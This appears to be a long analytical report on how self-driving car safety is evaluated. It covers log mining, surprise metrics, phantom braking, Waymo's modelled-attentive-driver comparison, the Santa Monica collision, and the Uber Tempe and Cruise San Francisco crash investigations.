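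AutoMine had the highest timestamp balanced accuracy in the 2026 challenge, but even a method with that score could return mostly irrelevant results. Suppose the score means that the method finds 77% of relevant moments and rejects 77% of the others, and that 2% of moments are relevant. Out of 100,000 moments, it would return 1,540 relevant ones and 22,540 irrelevant ones, so about 6% of the results would be relevant. Reviewers would still have to check the results by hand, and engineers would have to estimate how many events the search had missed.

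Some ways of removing false results would also remove the events of interest. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to check whether the described event is visible in the camera images, and discards the result if the model's answer is no. The system scored 27.91 on HOTA-Temporal, slightly above RefProg, but in a search for pedestrians detected behind buses, the same check could discard every case that only lidar had detected. It would be safer to search for the bus, which is visible in the camera images, and look for the pedestrian in a later review.

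Speed is another obstacle. *SMc2f* (2026) first compares the query with camera images to find promising three-second windows, then runs a generated program only on those. On Argoverse 2's validation logs, it scored 53.12, against 40.17 for the team's reproduction of RefProg, and roughly halved the processing time. The fastest version still took 21.1 seconds for one query on one log. At that speed, one graphics processor would need about 122 days to search 500,000 logs, although a company could divide the work among many processors.

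In a related task, NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge*, systems rank more than 600 videos by how well they match each of about 2,000 queries. Some queries describe both what happened and its cause, such as why a vehicle stopped. Submissions closed on 20 November 2026, with results due at the NeurIPS conference.

### Finding events nobody thought to describe

A query can find only events that someone thought to search for, whereas anomaly detection looks for anything unusual, for example by scoring each scene on how rare its contents are. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a language model to extract scene elements from written descriptions, then gives each element an inverse document frequency. This score is usually the logarithm of the ratio of all scenes to those containing the element, so rarer elements score higher. The team ranked the scenes, checked them by hand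 and selected 1,000. Such a search might find a horse on a motorway but miss an ordinary bus with an unexpected detection behind it.

Another approach compares what happened with what a model predicted. The Waymo paper *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) uses a neural network to predict the probabilities of a road user's future positions. The simplest measure of surprise is surprisal, −ln *P*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the probability the model gave to the observed outcome *x*. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6.

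Surprisal can be high even when the most likely outcome occurs. If a model gives ten outcomes 10% each, every one of them has a surprisal of 2.3. For continuous positions, it also depends on how finely engineers divide the road, since halving the size of each section roughly halves its probability. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose Residual Information:

ln(*P*max / *P*(*x*)),

where *P*max is the probability of the most likely outcome. It is zero whenever that outcome occurs, and the size of the sections largely cancels out.

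Both measures compare a prediction with an observed position. Bayesian surprise instead compares an earlier prediction with a newer one about the same future moment, so it can respond to sudden braking before the vehicle's position has changed much. It also rises when the model merely becomes more certain. For example, when a driver who has been indicating for a while changes lanes, the prediction changes, but the move is hardly surprising. The team's second new measure, Antithesis, counts only outcomes that were unlikely before and have become more likely.

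An invented example shows the difference. The percentages are the model's predictions for a car ahead with its indicator on.

| | Changes lane | Stays in lane | Brakes hard | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prediction | 50% | 49% | 1% | – | – |
| After the car starts to move sideways | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.62 | 0 |
| After the car starts to slow sharply | 10% | 10% | 80% | 3.19 | 3.51 |

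Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two recorded events, chosen because the movements were surprising. In one, a vehicle cut in front of another, and in the other, a vehicle stopped abruptly during a right turn. The demonstration shows that the measures can respond to such movements, but not how often they would respond to ordinary driving. The measures peaked higher and earlier when the predictions being compared were made further apart in time, while changing how far ahead the model predicted had no consistent effect.

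Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, changed one vehicle's recorded movement and calculated how much the predicted movements of the others changed. A large change means that the vehicles were affecting one another, even if nothing surprising happened in the recording. On the nuScenes dataset, the best version of this measure ranked scenes similarly to a model trained on human preferences, with a correlation above 0.82. Fewer than 10% of the scenes involved significant interaction, so a random sample of logs would be mostly uneventful driving.

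Engineers could apply such measures to the self-driving car's own movements to find moments when it slowed for no visible reason. Those moments would include both ghosts and real detections of hidden people. The measures would miss every hidden pedestrian the car did not react to, so engineers would still need the fixed-rule search to estimate a detection rate.

### Unwarranted braking

Software that reacts to fainter signals will usually detect more people, but it will also report more ghosts. Suppose engineers in the bus example lower the detection threshold, which raises the share of hidden pedestrians detected from 10% to 20% and the ghost rate from 0.1% to 1%. Over 500,000 passes, the software would detect 2,000 hidden pedestrians instead of 1,000, but false alarms in passes with nobody there would rise from 490 to 4,900. If the car brakes hard at each false alarm, the change could cause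 more harm than it prevents, especially to people in the vehicles behind.

The largest public record of unwarranted braking concerns driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise. In February 2022, the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating "phantom braking" in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the summary that closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 in total without duplicates.

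Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², which is firm braking. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Tesla's data partly matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests the switch may have contributed, but rerunning the same logs with and without radar would give stronger evidence than a change in complaints after the switch.

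Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often the braking happened. Complaints to NHTSA rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage, so publicity probably affected how many drivers reported an event. The summary gives no mileage, so we can't calculate a rate per mile. It lists 3,547 unique vehicles. If that number covers all the reports, they came from about 0.5% of the cars, at roughly seven reports per car, so they are far from independent.

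The same caution applies to where the braking happened. In an analysis published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), about a third of the complaints involved two-lane roads, for example with an oncoming truck in the distance. That would point to oncoming traffic as a trigger only if the cars did much less than a third of their assisted driving on such roads.

NHTSA found no crashes among the 25,900 reports. If the reports were independent and complete, the rule of three would put the crash risk below about 1 in 8,600 per reported event. The agency cited the low demonstrated hazard when it closed the case, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed. In February and March 2022, Tesla had released two software updates aimed at the problem, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but drivers may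 also have stopped reporting.

A car can also make false alarms less disruptive by reacting less strongly when it is unsure. In Dolgov's account, the Waymo car slowed and steered a little wider instead of stopping. Slowing from 10 m/s to 8 m/s shortens the braking distance from 10 m to 6.4 m, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s². Those 3.6 m could prevent a collision if a pedestrian does step out, and a false alarm delays the passengers by a second or two.

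## Comparing the car with a modelled human driver

A self-driving car can detect a pedestrian promptly, brake hard and still hit them. To judge its response, reviewers ask whether an attentive human driver in the same scene would have done better or worse. They can't repeat the event with a person at the wheel, so they run a closed-loop re-simulation in which a model of a human driver replaces the car's software.

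The drivers in crash records set a low standard for this comparison, since many of them were drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo instead uses NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Every real driver sometimes looks away from the road. Waymo (2022) describes the model as better at avoiding collisions than the typical human driver.

### When the modelled driver reacts

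Older models assume that drivers have a fixed reaction time, such as 1.25 s for brake lights. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu et al., 2024) argues that reaction time depends on how the situation develops. For example, a driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to slow down, so its brake lights don't call for an emergency response.

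In the model, timing starts when the scene first contradicts the driver's expectations. An annotator marks this moment on the recording, then a second moment when the danger has become clear. The time between the two is called the ramp-up time. If the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, the first moment is usually when its brake lights come on. The second is when the angle it fills in the driver's view is growing by 0.05 radians per second.

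The team fitted the model to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 people in their everyday driving. They left out drivers who were drowsy or had looked away. The result was

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

A driver who gets all the evidence at once responds after 0.63 s, and one who gets it over two seconds responds after 1.57 s. These times include moving the foot to the brake.

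The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in response times. The team also used the formula to predict average response times in four driving-simulator experiments, and it accounted for 62% of the variation between them. In the experiment with the slowest responses, it predicted an average of 2.36 s, but the actual average was 3.16 s. The formula seems to capture a real pattern, but attentive drivers differ a good deal, which a single predicted time does not show.

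Marking the two moments also takes judgement. Two annotators worked in parallel and discussed a case only if they disagreed by at least 0.3 s. The surprise measures of Dinparastdjadid and colleagues could replace some of this manual work.

### Braking, swerving and impact speed

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) combines the response time with a simulated manoeuvre. Once the response time has passed, the modelled driver brakes with a deceleration that grows by 30 m/s² every second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², after about 0.28 s of braking. The team derived the rate of increase and the maximum deceleration from human crashes and near-crashes.

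The simulation also tries braking while swerving left and right, and rules out any swerve that would leave the road or hit a kerb or sign. Waymo then counts the best of the three outcomes (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*). This makes NIEON harder to beat, because a real driver has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would turn out.

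If the simulated car hits the other road user, its speed at that moment is the impact speed. For a pedestrian, a risk curve from earlier injury research converts this speed into a probability of serious injury. For a collision between two vehicles, the calculation uses the sudden change in velocity and the direction of the force.

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between conflict avoidance, which includes keeping a safe distance and slowing where the view is blocked, and collision avoidance, the urgent braking or steering that follows if a conflict arises anyway. NIEON models only collision avoidance, so the simulated car moves exactly as the Waymo car did until an emergency begins and NIEON takes control.

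### Results from reconstructed fatal crashes

The team tested NIEON on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use them. In 39 cases, the simulated Waymo car could replace a driver who had to respond to someone else's unexpected action. It avoided 20 of these collisions without an urgent manoeuvre, and another vehicle hit it from behind in three. The remaining 16 required emergency braking or steering.

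| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence. Waymo's software also had the lower injury risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed, which is stronger evidence. If the two were equally good and the cases were independent, that would happen by chance once in 64 times. However, all six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they may all reflect the same strength. In three of the six, NIEON had not started to brake or steer before the impact.

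The comparison also depends on Waymo's own simulator, on a single reconstruction of each crash, and on scenes that left out most of the surrounding traffic.

Waymo also uses NIEON to decide whether new software is ready for driverless operation. According to Kusano and colleagues, the software has to match or beat the model in each group of test scenarios, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. The tests include pedestrians who step out from behind parked and double-parked vehicles. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo sets a stricter standard by reducing the constant in the response-time formula, which is similar to comparing the software with drivers who react faster. Because this constant can be changed, a comparison with "an attentive human" is hard to interpret without knowing its value.

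Later research suggests that real drivers behave in more complicated ways than NIEON. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes drivers who notice an oncoming vehicle, wait to see what it will do, and then act. Waymo fits response times separately for different kinds of conflict, which helps, but NIEON models a single emergency response. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, used a driving simulator to study which manoeuvres people choose and how they carry them out, because earlier experiments had concentrated on timing.

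*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* proposes a single model of how drivers choose, time and execute a manoeuvre, and notes a lack of models that cover all three across different scenarios. Much of this research has links to Waymo. Four of the seven contributors to an earlier version, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), disclosed that Waymo had employed them.

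### The Santa Monica collision

Waymo publicly applied its model to a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. The empty car then turned left into 24th Street and drove north in clear, dry weather.

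Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle through its right rear door, moved towards its front, and hurried across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistance agent called 911.

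The girl came from the car's left, and the impact was near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of the car's width. If the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her.

Waymo reported that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement linked the words "peer-reviewed model" to Waymo's 2022 description of NIEON. A scientific journal had published the response-time research in 2024, but SAE, the engineering society, published the study of the whole model only in April 2026, after Waymo's statement. Peer review of the method also doesn't check how Waymo applied it to this collision, and the statement included neither the log nor the model's inputs.

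NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January with its *ODI Resume* (2026) to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. The resume lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It also describes the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB's later account places the SUV, a Suburban, in a queue of traffic. Neither agency appears to have published a final finding by early December 2026.

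### How delay changes impact speed

The reported speeds make it possible to estimate how much sooner the car braked than the modelled human. A speed of 17 mph is 7.6 m/s. Suppose the girl came into view when the car was 6.1 m from the point of impact, and that the car and the human both brake at a constant 8.3 m/s². The distance is an assumption chosen to reproduce the reported speeds. If *v*₀ is the starting speed, *a* the deceleration, *d* the distance and *t* the delay before braking, the impact speed is

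*v* = √[*v*₀² − 2*a*(*d* − *v*₀*t*)].

With a delay of 0.4 s, the car travels 7.6 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 m before braking and has about 3.1 m left.

| Delay before braking | Distance left for braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 3.1 m | 6 mph |
| 0.65 s | 1.2 m | 14 mph |
| 0.9 s | None | 17 mph |

An extra half-second of delay adds 3.8 m of travel, more than the whole braking distance, so the car hits the girl at its full starting speed. An extra quarter of a second raises the impact speed from 6 mph to 14 mph. Waymo's two figures therefore imply that the car began to brake about 0.25 s before the modelled human, provided both braked in the same way. This gap doesn't depend on the assumed 6.1 m.

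The modelled human's delay of 0.65 s is close to the 0.63 s that the rear-end formula gives for sudden evidence, although Waymo fits other kinds of conflict separately. The estimated impact speed is very sensitive to this delay. A human who reacted 0.1 s sooner would have hit the girl at about 11 mph, and one who reacted 0.1 s later at about 16 mph. Since the annotators in the rear-end study could differ by almost 0.3 s without discussing it, the estimate of "approximately 14 mph" should probably have a wide margin of error.

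### The choice of starting speed

A careful driver who saw a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time might have slowed down before the girl appeared. NIEON can't model this because it starts at the car's own speed. The comparison therefore leaves out the decision whether to slow down early, which may have been the most important one.

The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) separates "careful" driving, which means recognising a risk in time, from "competent" driving in the emergency itself. NIEON tests competence. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise simulated testing more generally for concentrating on collision avoidance instead of driving behaviour as a whole.

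The example above shows how much the starting speed matters. The distance and delays stay the same, and only the starting speed changes.

| Starting speed | Modelled human, braking after 0.65 s | Waymo car, braking after 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits at 9 mph | Stops 0.7 m short |
| 14 mph | Hits at 5 mph | Stops 1.2 m short |
| 13 mph | Stops 0.3 m short | Stops 1.7 m short |

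In this example, driving 3 mph slower helps the human about as much as reacting faster helped the car. The exact speeds depend on the assumed delays. If the car braked after 0.2 s and the human after 0.45 s, with the distance adjusted to match, a human starting at 13 mph would still hit the girl at about 3 mph.

Keeping the distance fixed is also a choice, because a driver who had slowed earlier in the street would have been further away when the girl ran out, and might not have reached her path until she had crossed.

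One of the Chandler crashes shows the same effect. The real driver was driving just below the speed limit, while the simulated Waymo car drove at the limit. NIEON was simulated at the Waymo car's higher speed, could not slow to below the real driver's impact speed, and had a slightly higher injury risk than in the original fatal crash.

In Waymo's defence, it deliberately starts the modelled driver at the car's speed to isolate the emergency response. Scanlon and colleagues say the comparison should be read only as an evaluation of that response, and suggest a separate reference model for conflict avoidance. The method can also favour the modelled human. In Chandler, the Waymo car's ordinary driving prevented 20 of the 36 avoidable collisions before any emergency arose, and NIEON received credit for preventing all 20.

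Real drivers may also have been going faster than 17 mph. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, says that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit while many people in school zones do not. In the example, a human driving at the crash site's 25 mph limit would cover 7.3 m in 0.65 s and hit the girl before starting to brake.

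The comparison is a good reply to the claim that a typical driver would have avoided her, but it doesn't show that a careful driver would have hit her. The figures support the narrower conclusion that, from 17 mph, the car braked sooner than Waymo's model of an attentive human. They don't show whether 17 mph was a reasonable speed.

The car may also have broken a speed limit just before the collision, but the published facts don't establish that it did. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, because the crash happened about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph at 8.3 m/s² takes about 3 m, which leaves 9 m between the end of the zone and the start of braking. A car could accelerate gently from 15 mph to 17 mph in that distance, at only 0.7 m/s².

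### Data that would settle the question

The speed record from the turn onwards would show whether the car exceeded 15 mph in the slower zone, and whether it sped up or slowed down as it approached the queue. The object list and predicted paths would help show whether the software had recognised the children and the crossing guard, and whether it allowed for someone stepping out from between the vehicles.

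To check the 14 mph figure, outside reviewers would need the moments that Waymo marked as the beginning and end of the surprise, the constant in the response-time formula, and the simulated paths of the girl and the car. They would also need the modelled driver's viewpoint. A person in the driver's seat sits well behind the front bumper, so sensors at the front of the car might detect a child emerging from behind an SUV before the person could see her.

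With these inputs, reviewers could rerun the scene at a range of starting speeds and response times. They would then need to know which speeds are realistic, and Waymo may already have some of that information. Kusano and colleagues mention that the company's cars record how surrounding traffic behaves and that Waymo uses these recordings to design tests. The speeds of human drivers passing the same school at drop-off time, with a queue in the opposite lane, would be a much better starting point than the Waymo car's own speed. If most of these drivers drove at 20 mph, Waymo's comparison would overstate how well human drivers would have done, but if most slowed to 12 mph, many attentive drivers would probably have stopped in time.

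## Crash investigations that relied on logs

Outside reviewers rarely obtain the data needed to answer questions like those about the Santa Monica collision, but in three earlier crashes they obtained at least some of it. Federal investigators received comprehensive data after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Cruise published outside analyses of its records after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, the plaintiffs' side recovered crash data that Tesla had said could not be found.

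### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS). A safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, sat behind the wheel.

Within days, police released video from a dashboard camera. In it, the woman appears out of the darkness about two seconds before impact, which made the crash look almost unavoidable. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) warns that the camera made the road look much darker than it was. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards the site and could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet (194 m). The officer knew where to look, so this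 probably overstates how far away a driver would have noticed the woman, but it is several times the distance the video suggests.

The log showed that radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 m away. The table shows how the software tracked her from then on.

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
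| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
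| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

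The car lost a few miles per hour before the impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian, but the more damaging fault was that it ignored an object's earlier positions whenever it gave the object a new label. Software needs at least two positions to work out where an object is heading, so after each change the program could not detect her sideways movement and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the program assumed that she was a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. Under either prediction, she would not be in front of the car.

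If the program had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross. But it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that the design did not consider jaywalking, although operators said they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives.

### The delay before braking

Uber had deliberately built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. The car did not warn the operator that the second had begun. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

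The recorded speeds allow an estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of impact. At the software's maximum braking of 7 m/s², the car needed 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 m to stop, so it would have hit even if the software had braked immediately.

Braking without the delay could still have reduced the impact speed, but only from 39 mph to about 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase. It could raise deceleration by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 s to reach full braking. After the crash, Uber raised this limit to 20 m/s² per second. With the higher limit and no delay, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph.

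A correct prediction would have helped far more. The car was about 50 m away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 s before the impact, and even with both of the original limits the car could have stopped in about 42 m.

### What the Tempe log left out

Investigators could not tell from the log why the operator did nothing. She told them that just before the crash she had been using a tablet that displayed the route and let her flag unusual events, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for about 19 minutes. A camera facing her recorded her looking down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before, but did not capture what she was looking at. Records from a video-streaming company showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

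The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The evidence about Uber came mostly from interviews and company documents. In late 2017, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the video of them at work. A reviewer with only the log could have found that the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and delayed braking, but not why a distracted operator was the main safeguard against both problems.

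The car's system reported no sensor or computer failures during the trip. Every step in the table, including the late alert, followed from how Uber had designed the software.

### Rerunning the crash with revised software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By then Uber had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber had also put a second operator back in each car.

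The company then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the car correctly identified the pedestrian from about 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross its path. It began braking more than 4 s before the original impact and did not hit her.

This result is plausible, since the old software had detected her from even further away, but it is weaker evidence about pedestrians in general. Uber ran the simulation, and its engineers had changed the software after studying this crash. The simulation also used "known pedestrian positions", so it is unclear how much the new software had to work out from the original sensor data. A fairer test would add crossings that the engineers had not seen, along with ordinary drives to count false alarms. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but only for speeds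 up to 25 mph, and the crash happened at 39 mph.

Volvo also simulated the crash, using the XC90's own emergency braking and 20 variations of the woman's speed and crossing angle. Uber had arranged to switch this braking off whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In the simulations, Volvo's system avoided her in 17 cases, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get across, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Testing several paths is better than relying on one, because a small change in her speed could decide the outcome. However, Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 44 mph when the braking would have begun, and the system was designed to handle pedestrians only up to 43 mph. After the crash, Uber and Volvo engineers solved the radar conflict and left Volvo's system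 on.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath.

The first public accounts each left out part of this. The fire department's statement and early news reports mentioned only the robotaxi. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), responded by showing reporters a video that ended around the moment its car hit her. It also told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" afterwards. The staff who drafted that sentence did not yet know that the car had moved again, but the company kept using it after senior managers had discussed the dragging on the morning of 3 October. *Forbes* reported the dragging three days later,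 citing a local politician.

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published two investigations that it had paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the log. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both investigations and criticises some of their conclusions. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

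| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 s | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, while the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 s | The software correctly classifies her for the last time |
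| −0.25 s | The software sends steering and braking commands, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to move again |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

### Whether the Cruise car could have stopped

The software had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly, and from about 4.8 s before the Cruise car's impact, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not what would happen if they hit each other.

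Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had begun to brake 0.78 s before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. That was 2.1 s after the Nissan hit her, so software that treated a person being hit in the next lane as a reason to brake would have had about two seconds to start braking. Exponent also concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

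Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, assuming a reaction time of 2.0–3.0 s for an unexpected hazard at night. This conclusion seems fair for most people, since only the quickest drivers in that range would have avoided her with 2.1 s available. But human performance is a low standard for a car that had been tracking everyone involved.

Like critics of the Santa Monica comparison, Koopman examines the car's earlier behaviour. While the woman was walking across the Cruise car's own lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 mph to 13.5 mph because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that accelerating towards her may still have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

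### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software used the other object's tracked position just before the impact to estimate which side of the car had been hit, and chose its response accordingly. In this case, the car's own body hid most of the woman from the relevant lidars. They could measure only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, and the software placed her at the side of the car although she was in front of it.

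The software took the crash to be a side collision, so it selected a pull-over to the outermost lane, a manoeuvre meant to get a damaged or disabled car out of traffic. If it had detected a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The car was already in the outermost lane, but someone had labelled the edge of the lane wrongly in the map, so the software did not classify the car's position as a place to stop and moved the car forward to find another.

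Correcting either fault would probably have kept the car still, so the but-for test treats them alike. Exponent nonetheless calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. This ranking matters for repairs because a better way of locating impacts would help everywhere, whereas fixing the map would protect only one street. The software also kept losing track of whether the object was a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the response, because after a collision the software treated everything other than vehicles as a possible person.

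The car's left wide-angle camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not track them. The car stopped only because her body was resisting the wheels, which made their speeds differ, and the software treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

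Remote assistance could not have prevented the second movement, because the car waited only a twentieth of a second before starting it. The agents in Arizona connected while the car was pulling over. In notes from an internal review, one of them describes seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of the agents quoted in the notes, and found no sign that anyone at Cruise had spoken to them until more than a week after the crash.

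### How regulators learned of the dragging

Police let Cruise take the car back to its own building instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video. Cruise could then start copying the data. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which included the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m. The company's system didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished processing everything else. By then an engineer had worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45 a.m.

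Later that morning, Cruise employees met regulators by video call. They planned to play the full video and answer questions, expecting it to show what had happened without further explanation. At the meeting with NHTSA, the picture kept freezing, and at one point the presenter stopped the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody mentioned the car's second movement. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete file that afternoon, and agency staff discovered the dragging when they watched it.

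The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says that the footage it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full video. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not establish whether they had. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably did play it all, and that connection problems probably kept the DMV from seeing the end. It considered the dispute largely irrelevant because Cruise should have told the regulators what had happened.

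Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA were also incomplete. The agency's rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of the first report, filed on 3 October, and said in the second, a week later, that there was nothing new. A paralegal had prepared both. After GM pressed for a fuller account, Cruise acknowledged in its third report, on 3 November, that the car had pulled the woman forward.

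On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, and a recall followed. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. S&P Global reports that GM blamed the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, so the crash was at most one of several reasons.

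Both investigations have limits. Exponent depended on data and explanations from Cruise, and Cruise removed most details of how the software tracked the woman before publishing the analysis. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

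### Key Largo, April 2019

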